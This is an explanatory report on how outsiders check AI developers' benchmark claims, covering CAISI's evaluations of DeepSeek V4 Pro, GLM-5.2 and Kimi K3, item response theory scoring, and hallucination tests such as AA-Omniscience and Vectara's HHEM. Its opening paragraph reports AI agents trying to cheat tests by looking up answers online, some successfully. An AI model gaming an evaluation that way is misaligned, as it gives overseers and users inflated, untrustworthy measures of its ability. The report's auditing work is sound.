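To find such cases, CAISI gave AI reviewers a list of known tricks for each benchmark and had them read the logs. People then confirmed the successful attempts. The reviewers may have missed some, but the effect on these scores was small, at two tasks out of 498, or 0.4 percentage points. CAISI found no successful lookups by the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in these tests. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, so lookup could affect scores more with today's stronger agents if more of their attempts succeed.

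Answer lookup during a test is easier to remove than training contamination because it depends on the harness rather than the weights. A checker can block the network, clean the environment and rerun the test. But if the checker copies the developer's harness and leaves internet access on, the agent may find the same answers and reproduce the inflated score.

### Public and private tests

Keeping questions secret prevents most of these problems, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI, for example, found many mistakes in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified and which had shown fewer signs of contamination. In eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the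 recommendation. OpenAI's automated review, with a final check by a researcher, counted 200 broken tasks, and its human engineers counted 249.

By either count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. A few of those tasks have tests that are too lenient, which could explain some of the passes. If the tasks had been private, only the organisation running the benchmark could have done this audit.

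Truong and colleagues also point out that a company with a private benchmark may sell access or advice to the developers it ranks, and outsiders can't check whether it favours its customers. They propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it works. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, by publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can then judge a test's design, though they still can't spot a faulty question.

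To test a closed model on private questions, a checker has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A checker with large enough machines can run an open-weight model without showing the questions to anyone, but a checker who rents a hosting service has to trust the host not to record them.

Publishing test questions lets others inspect the basis for earlier results, but it also lets new models train on them. Scale AI tried to balance the two by delaying publication of GSM1k. It promised to release the problems by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from separate families reached 95%, and held back a small reserve in case the main set leaked.

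## Testing on benchmarks the developer did not choose

To find out whether a developer picked benchmarks that suit its model, a checker has to test the model on a set the developer had no part in choosing. Writing new questions for one benchmark can show only whether the model has learned that benchmark's answers.

The fullest example is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. But across nine benchmarks, it judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI read the results on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks as putting V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

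DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest than its scores suggest. In its report, it places the model's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, took this as an admission that V4 was about half a year behind. CAISI's estimate of the lag is two to five months longer than DeepSeek's, and six months longer than DeepSeek's results table suggests.

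### Nine benchmarks, two patterns

CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, which avoids most of the hosting faults that Epoch AI found. V4 Pro scored 90.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's figure of 90.1%, so a serious configuration error is unlikely, at least for plain questions. GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve tools, so this score can't rule out a fault in how V4 Pro used tools on the agentic tests.

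| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32 | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Public | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| FrontierScience (hard science problems) | Public | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
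| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | No result | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 94 | 92 | 99 |

"Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report omits seven of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven.

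Both of the tests with restricted questions are among the three poor results. Contamination, or heavy practice on public tasks, would produce that pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows a similar one. It trails Opus 4.6 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench, while V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 and 16. Unless OpenAI also trained its model too closely on public tests, PortBench is probably just better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

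SWE-bench Verified is the other benchmark that both DeepSeek and CAISI ran, and their scores differ much more there than on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek reported a near tie, with 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent software and token budget. V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's, and Opus only about 2 points lower, perhaps because DeepSeek had tested V4 Pro in its own software. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since CAISI's score for V4 Pro has a standard error of 2.8 points.

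### Turning task results into one number

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for analysing exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model passes the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of passing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% if the task is one unit easier and falls to 27% if it is one unit harder. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a program finds the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. CAISI's table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Models that took different tests can be placed on one scale as long as enough of the tests overlap.

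Suppose four tasks have difficulties of −1, 0, 2 and 3, and a model passes two of them. The best estimate of its ability, θ, is the value at which the expected number of passes is also two. At θ = 1, the probabilities of passing the four tasks are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, which add up to 2, so the estimate is 1.

In this version of IRT, the estimate doesn't depend on which two tasks the model passed. A model that failed the two easy tasks and passed the two hard ones would get the same estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that such a pattern is surprising even when the final score is ordinary, but the score alone doesn't reveal it.

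CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of passing a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. Opus's 199-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. If V4 Pro passes a task half the time, Opus should pass it about 76% of the time. If V4 Pro passes 95% of the time, Opus should pass about 98% of the time, so an easy benchmark would barely show the difference.

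To express the result in months, CAISI looks for the American model with about the same ability and counts back to its release.

All this relies on one number to describe a model's ability, which works poorly for V4 Pro. Its score of 800 combines near-equality with Opus 4.6 in some fields and a large deficit in others, so a different mix of tests would give a different score. CAISI's 28-point margin of error doesn't include that uncertainty, because it applies only to the chosen benchmarks.

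### How much depends on three tests

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three benchmarks explain the large difference in ability scores, and they criticize each one. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest using item response theory (IRT). PortBench is private. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

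They are right about the influence of these tests. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight and divides each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only test of hacking, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench gets a tenth, so half the weight falls on the three tests where V4 Pro did badly. With these weights, V4 Pro's average score is 7.7 points below Opus 4.6's over all nine benchmarks, but only 0.6 points below without those three.

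Leaving out the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags would be hard to justify. Every model scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests and at least 87% on GPQA-Diamond, so those tests can show little difference between models. CAISI also says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It was less careful in presenting them, because its chart comparing DeepSeek's benchmarks with its own includes only those of its own on which V4 Pro lags. Readers who look only at the chart and not the table will miss the four benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported and on which V4 Pro did well.

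The complaints about the individual tests are weaker. CAISI scored every model's ARC-AGI-2 results the same way, so the method can't easily explain a 17-point deficit. Estimating a score from part of a benchmark can work well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a 2025 study that cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions. But CAISI doesn't say how it chose the hacking challenges or how many V4 Pro attempted, so the 32% deserves less trust than the other scores.

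No way of weighting benchmarks is correct for every purpose. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the index equally between knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, with no separate category for hacking. A government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the total, while a company choosing a model to summarise contracts might give it nothing.

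### Token budgets and agent software

CAISI limited each attempt at an agentic task to a budget of weighted tokens, which it calculates as

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input is usually much larger than unique input because the software feeds the earlier conversation back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million input tokens in total uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, just under the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. The limit for PortBench and the hacking challenges was 1 million.

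A fixed token budget penalises models that need many tokens to reach an answer. DeepSeek limited its coding tests differently, allowing 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI's approach treats every model alike, but the same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others. A budget in dollars might have helped V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

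Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller systems such as Claude Code. They write that simple set-ups make moving an application to another programming language look impossible, although someone had just moved Bun, a large software project, from Zig to Rust. That example is weak evidence against PortBench, because GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it with the simple agent.

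They propose running each model with the software and prompts that suit it best. This would probably raise most scores, but it might not close the gap, because Opus 4.6 would benefit from Claude Code too. DeepSeek has since made the experiment easier. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that in August DeepSeek replaced the preview CAISI had tested with a final version, V4-Pro-0813, and released the harness it had used for its benchmarks. But testing the new version would not settle the dispute about the preview.

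Both critics consider the benchmarks flawed, but Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Nathan Lambert does.

### A tester with a national interest

The Decoder writes in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The worry is reasonable, because the commerce secretary used CAISI's previous DeepSeek evaluation to declare American dominance.

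CAISI has also published results that favor DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. But seven months later, CAISI reported that the cost advantage had mostly passed to DeepSeek and called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek's weak spots have stayed the same. In 2025, its models trailed most in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

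A government tester can also be selective about what it publishes. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' ability to spread party messaging. That omission benefits the Chinese developers, so it isn't evidence that CAISI is hostile to them.

Outsiders can repeat CAISI's public tests on the downloaded weights, but will have to take the PortBench result on trust until CAISI publishes more about it.

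### Smaller gaps on other indexes

Other independent measurements put V4 Pro much closer to the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index to find the first closed model that matched each leading open one. It puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's own table gave CAISI almost exactly the same impression, so the low figure can't be the result of self-reporting and more likely reflects the choice of tests.

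Even on that index, open models trail GPT-5.5 by more on some tests than on the average. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives V4 Pro 52 points overall and GPT-5.5 60. On a hard test of coding and command-line work, the three best open models scored 43% to 46%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. On research-level physics problems, they scored 4% to 12%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5.

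Using its own index, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's figure of eight months is twice the first average but well within the range of the second. The Decoder's stronger objection is that the Artificial Analysis index shows the gap holding fairly steady, while CAISI finds that it is growing.

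### GLM-5.2 and the claim to match Opus

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It described the model as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with capability "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" at similar token use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the claim about open-source models but undermines the comparison with Claude.

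CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. But it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a difference of about three standard errors. CAISI had already measured the older Opus 4.6 at 60%. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, 75.3% to 87.1%, so the deficit isn't confined to private questions. The two models were close in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, as V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 had been.

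CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 at its best. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower, which would have put GLM-5.2 behind Opus 4.8 on at least two of the three tests.

CAISI's overall score placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The equivalent gap for V4 Pro was eight months, but CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations, so some of the two-month improvement may come from the new selection. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did worst relative to Opus 4.6, and include a new hacking test, ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists scores for both models, GLM-5.2 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on the hacking challenges and is within about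 2 points of it on the rest. Committing to a set of tests in advance protects a single evaluation from cherry-picking, but it doesn't make evaluations with different sets comparable.

Z.ai had published no results for hacking. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 there, a lag of about four months.

### Kimi K3 and an estimate from one benchmark

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint evaluation that covered only hacking.

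The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American models, which UK AISI and CAISI didn't name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

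The agencies also estimated K3's overall hacking ability with IRT, as CAISI had done for GLM-5.2. They had to rely on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what they could run, and they gave this estimate a wider margin of error than the others. The wider margin doesn't make up for the missing kinds of task, since a model that is unusually poor at attacking a browser could be better at other kinds of hacking.

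A second test, which the IRT estimate doesn't include, gives some support for the direction of the result. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. This is a considerable achievement for a model anyone can now download, and it fits Moonshot's description of K3 as an agentic model, which TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* repeats. The network had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a real company.

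The agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Because the evaluation covered only hacking, it neither confirms nor refutes claims about K3's coding or general ability.

### Public and private benchmarks

The three evaluations do not show whether open models generally do worse on private questions. A 2026 analysis examined this using about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

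For each benchmark, the method measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, to when an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The gap was smallest around then and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

The analysis has several weaknesses:

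- Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on scores that developers reported or submitted, or on tests with inconsistent settings. None of the private ones do. The comparison between public and private is therefore partly one between self-reported and independent scores.
- Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a faulty host would lower the open models' scores.
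- Some "private" questions have reached closed developers. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI means sending the puzzles to their developers' servers. Both could make the private gap look too large.
- Few benchmarks include every major model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have changed each result, and the researchers overruled it in some cases.
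- All three of the reasoning benchmarks are private, so open models might be weak at reasoning rather than at unseen questions.

A difference of about four months is large enough that these problems may not explain all of it, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suggests how such a difference could arise without leaked questions. The leading American companies pay large sums for new training tasks, and companies close behind them, often Chinese, buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore keep up on well-known benchmarks for which similar training tasks can be built. The purchased tasks help less with unusual tests such as ARC-AGI-2, where Lambert finds open models very far behind. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute open models' success to overfitting, because they do unexpectedly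 well on many obscure benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private datasets in October 2026. In April, the best open models were 6 points behind the leader. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Private questions may have contributed to the wider gap, but the index also gained new and harder tests, and both open and closed developers had released new models.

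## Checking claims about truthfulness and hallucination

Most of the tests described so far count only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is truthful. "Truthful" can also mean at least three things: that a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, that it expresses uncertainty when it lacks the answer, or that it sticks to a text the user provides. A model can do one of these well and another badly, so checking a claim that a model "hallucinates less" requires knowing which one the developer means.

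### Three tests and what they count

TruthfulQA tests resistance to misconceptions. Its 817 questions invite the model to repeat something false that many people believe, such as the idea that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A judge decides whether each answer is true and whether it is informative, and the usual score requires both:

score = answers that are both true and informative / all questions.

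If answers did not also have to be informative, a model could get a perfect score by evading every question. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports each part of the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. On a sample of 100 questions, 66 answers were true, 69 were informative and 59 were both, so the model scored 59%.

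AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests whether a model admits ignorance. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries, and models are free to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that an AI agent writes the questions from reliable source texts and that people then review them. If C answers are correct, I are incorrect, P are partly correct and A are not attempted, out of N questions, the three published results are:

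accuracy = C / N

hallucination rate = I / (I + P + A)

index = 100 × (C − I) / N.

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score zero. Only three models scored above zero when the index launched, so that model would have beaten nearly all the others.

Vectara tests faithfulness to a text. It gives each model a set of articles to summarise, and its detection program, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 (unfaithful to the article) to 1 (fully consistent). Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

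hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the model summarised.

The detector compares the summary only with the article, so a true statement counts as a hallucination if the article doesn't support it.

AA-Omniscience and Vectara both publish a "hallucination rate", but with different denominators.

| Test | Denominator | A way to improve the score without becoming more reliable |
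|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | All questions | Learn the answers to a well-known public test |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Questions not answered correctly | Decline nearly everything |
| Vectara hallucination rate | Articles summarised | Refuse the difficult articles |

Vectara publishes an answer rate to expose the trick in the last row, and Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy to expose the trick in the row above. A developer who quotes only the hallucination rate omits the figure that would help readers detect the trick.

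### Reading an AA-Omniscience rate

It's easy to misread a hallucination rate of 94% as meaning that 94% of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines the rate as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't correct. To find how often the model is wrong overall, a reader also needs its accuracy:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

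Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly and have hallucination rates of 94% and 28%. The first gives wrong answers to 0.50 × 0.94 = 47% of all questions, and the second to 0.50 × 0.28 = 14%. Their index scores would be 3 and 36. If neither gives partly correct answers, 48% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 22% of the second's.

When two models differ in accuracy, the one with the lower hallucination rate can be wrong more often. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, but is wrong only 10% of the time. A model with 10% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 30% is wrong 27% of the time. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the correct answer, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often users will get false information.

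This affects real rankings. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best accuracy of any model, 57%. Its index was 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. If the other 6% were partial answers or refusals, its hallucination rate was about 37 / 43, or 86%. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest, 25%.

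Scores from different months may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis upgraded the models that grade answers in August 2026 and removed "saturated" questions in version 1.1, released in October. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy and index but not its hallucination rate, because the formula for that rate excludes correct answers. Suppose a model has 50% accuracy and a 94% hallucination rate on 6,000 questions, and the new version drops 1,000 that it had answered correctly. Its accuracy falls to 40% and its index from 3 to about −16, even though the model hasn't changed and its hallucination rate is still 94%.

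Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions and kept the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. If a few developers had trained heavily on the public questions, their models should score unusually well on those questions relative to the private ones. This is better evidence against leaked questions than most benchmarks offer, although a correlation can't rule out a small advantage shared by every model.

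### One model in several rankings

GPT-5 is closed, but several groups tested it for hallucination within a few months in 2025, and their results show how much its ranking depends on the test. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranks two versions of GPT-5 first and second of 37 models for "hallucination control", based on tests of factual accuracy and consistency with context. Artificial Analysis' announcement of its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025) places GPT-5 near the top for accuracy but far from the top for hallucination rate. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had GPT-5 near the top in August, but the model did much worse after Vectara changed the articles in its test later that year.

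| Test | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| HKU Business School, hallucination control | First of 37 models |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Second |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | More than three times that of the best model, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| Vectara, August 2025 | 1.4%, 13th of about 160 |
| Vectara, rebuilt version | Over 10% |

The testers didn't all use the same reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference. Still, OpenAI could have accurately quoted the first result and a competitor the third.

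Open-weight models show the same pattern. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was one of the two most accurate open models on AA-Omniscience when the benchmark launched. But in Vectara's August ranking its hallucination rate was 7.7%, about twice the 3.7% of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny Alibaba model. Summarising an article faithfully takes little knowledge, and a model with more knowledge can add more that isn't in the article.

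### What the developers of recent open models claimed

Second-hand reports from June 2026 give AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 28% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures predate the new graders and version 1.1, so they may not match today's leaderboard. They suggest that the two leading open models here, released within months of each other, behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly.

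The closest DeepSeek came to a claim about hallucination was reporting that V4 Pro scored 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified. That score measures knowledge, so V4 Pro's reported hallucination rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience doesn't contradict it. But the score doesn't show how many of the other 42.1% of questions V4 Pro answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. If it answered 94% of those wrongly, the rate reported on AA-Omniscience, then it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions (0.421 × 0.94).

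SemiAnalysis, a research company, lists results that DeepSeek published for V4 Pro, including 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. This score also doesn't show whether the model was wrong on the remaining 62.3% or said it didn't know.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus on coding. If the reported rates are right, GLM-5.2 was somewhat better than Opus 4.8 at declining questions it couldn't answer, so the developer's main claims can leave out a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

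Moonshot emphasised agentic work for Kimi K3. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* covers the launch in detail, including results for office tasks, automation and web development, but gives no hallucination rate. It also reports K3's score of 57 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but that score combines nine tests, so readers can't derive a hallucination rate from it.

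### DeepSeek's claim about R1-0528

DeepSeek made a claim about hallucination that outsiders could test when it updated its R1 reasoning model in May 2025. In the model card for the new version, R1-0528, DeepSeek wrote that "this version also offers a reduced hallucination rate", without giving a number or naming a task. According to GDN Online, DeepSeek said in a longer post on the Chinese social network WeChat that hallucinations had fallen by about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising. Global Neighbours' *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* also lists reading comprehension.

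The part about summarising makes a testable claim that R1-0528 adds unsupported statements to summaries 45–50% less often than R1 does. Vectara had tested both versions by August 2025. It sent 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, to each model on its leaderboard and calculated the rates from the 831 that every model summarised.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Average summary length (words) |
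|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9% | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 8.0% | 79 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 139 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.5% | 78 |

The rate of flagged summaries fell from 14.3% for R1 to 7.7% for R1-0528, a 46% reduction, which is inside the range DeepSeek gave. On 831 documents, that is about 119 flagged summaries for R1 and 64 for R1-0528. The 6.6-point difference is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, a sample of this size is compatible with any reduction from about 28% to 60%, so it is partly luck that the measured figure falls inside DeepSeek's range.

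Shorter summaries can't explain the improvement either, since R1-0528's summaries were nearly twice as long and so had more room for unsupported claims.

The match would mean less if DeepSeek had also used Vectara's test. Vectara had published the source documents and the models' summaries, so any developer could have used them to measure its progress or train its models. The news reports don't specify which test DeepSeek used.

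DeepSeek also chose a favourable starting point for its claim of a "reduced hallucination rate". R1 ranked 146th of about 160 models on Vectara's list, and its update, R1-0528, rose only to 120th, so its rate was still high compared with most other models on the list. V3, the older DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training, had half the hallucination rate of R1-0528.

The improvement does not clearly extend to factual questions. *DeepSeek 更新 DeepSeek-R1-0528,性能强劲直追OpenAI o3* reproduces DeepSeek's own results, in which R1-0528 answered 27.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, down from 30.1% for R1. The drop could come from an increase in wrong answers or in honest refusals, and the share correct doesn't show which. So DeepSeek's figure for summarising held up in an independent check, but the unqualified sentence on its model card goes further than the evidence.

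### How often the detector is wrong

Vectara's figures depend on HHEM, which makes mistakes. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compares HHEM with FACTS, a Google method that uses general-purpose language models as judges. Vectara tried three pairs of judges on summaries by the original R1 and V3.

| Detector | R1 | V3 | R1 / V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 |
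| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.4 |

R1 had the higher hallucination rate under all four methods, but its rate was 3–4% with the language-model judges, not 14%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a higher rate than GPT-4o under HHEM (2.4% against 1.5%) but a lower one with all three pairs of judges.

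Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a hallucination. One article in Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* says police found "plants" in an "elaborate grow house", and R1's summary calls them cannabis. In its summary of another article, R1 adds that the film *Rio* is animated. Both additions are true, and Vectara calls them "benign" hallucinations. They still count as errors in the test because the model was supposed to use only the article. A lawyer who wants an exact summary of a contract would probably agree with that rule, but someone catching up on the news might prefer R1's version.

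To check HHEM, Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and had five people review all 100 summaries.

| Model | Hallucinated, according to people | Benign | Not benign | Agreement with HHEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 | 70% |

HHEM was therefore wrong about 6 of R1's summaries and 15 of V3's. Vectara doesn't say how many of these errors were missed hallucinations and how many were false alarms, but the design of the check limits the possibilities. HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair, so its flags for the two models must add up to 50. The only totals that fit the table are 40 to 46 flags for R1 and 4 to 10 for V3. HHEM must then have missed 12 to 15 of the 19 V3 summaries that people considered hallucinated, and raised at most three false alarms on V3's other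 summaries.

These error rates don't apply to the whole leaderboard, because Vectara chose pairs on which HHEM judged the two models' summaries differently. HHEM had passed V3's summary in most of those pairs, so the sample was bound to contain many of its misses on V3. Still, about three in ten of the V3 summaries that HHEM passed in this sample contained something unsupported. If HHEM also misses many hallucinations on other articles, V3's true hallucination rate could be well above 3.9%.

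A detector that makes mistakes can still rank models correctly. If it catches a share s of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags a share f of faithful ones, then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate.

If a detector flags summaries with hallucinations more often than summaries without them, and both rates are the same for every model, a model with a higher true hallucination rate will also have a higher measured rate. The ranking can be wrong when the detector is better at catching one model's errors than another's. R1 may be a case of this, because it often makes benign additions that HHEM is good at spotting and the language-model judges mostly are not. The simplest judge agreed with people on only 14% of R1's summaries.

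People found almost the same number of non-benign hallucinations in both models' summaries, 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. The sample is too small and unusual to show that the models were equally reliable, but the result raises the question of whether R1-0528 makes fewer false statements. DeepSeek could have nearly halved Vectara's rate just by training the model to add fewer harmless facts. To find out, people would need to sort R1-0528's errors into benign and non-benign ones.

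Vectara sells HHEM and had its own language model in fifth place on the August leaderboard, so its conclusion that HHEM beats language-model judges deserves some caution. Its researchers have since built a language-model judge, FaithJudge, which uses hallucinations labelled by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge and gives the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for building it.

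### The rebuilt leaderboard

By late 2025, many models were so close together at the top of Vectara's leaderboard that their order meant little. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% on 831 documents, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so its 95% interval ran from roughly 0.6% to 2.2%. Models from 1st to 30th place had scores in that range.

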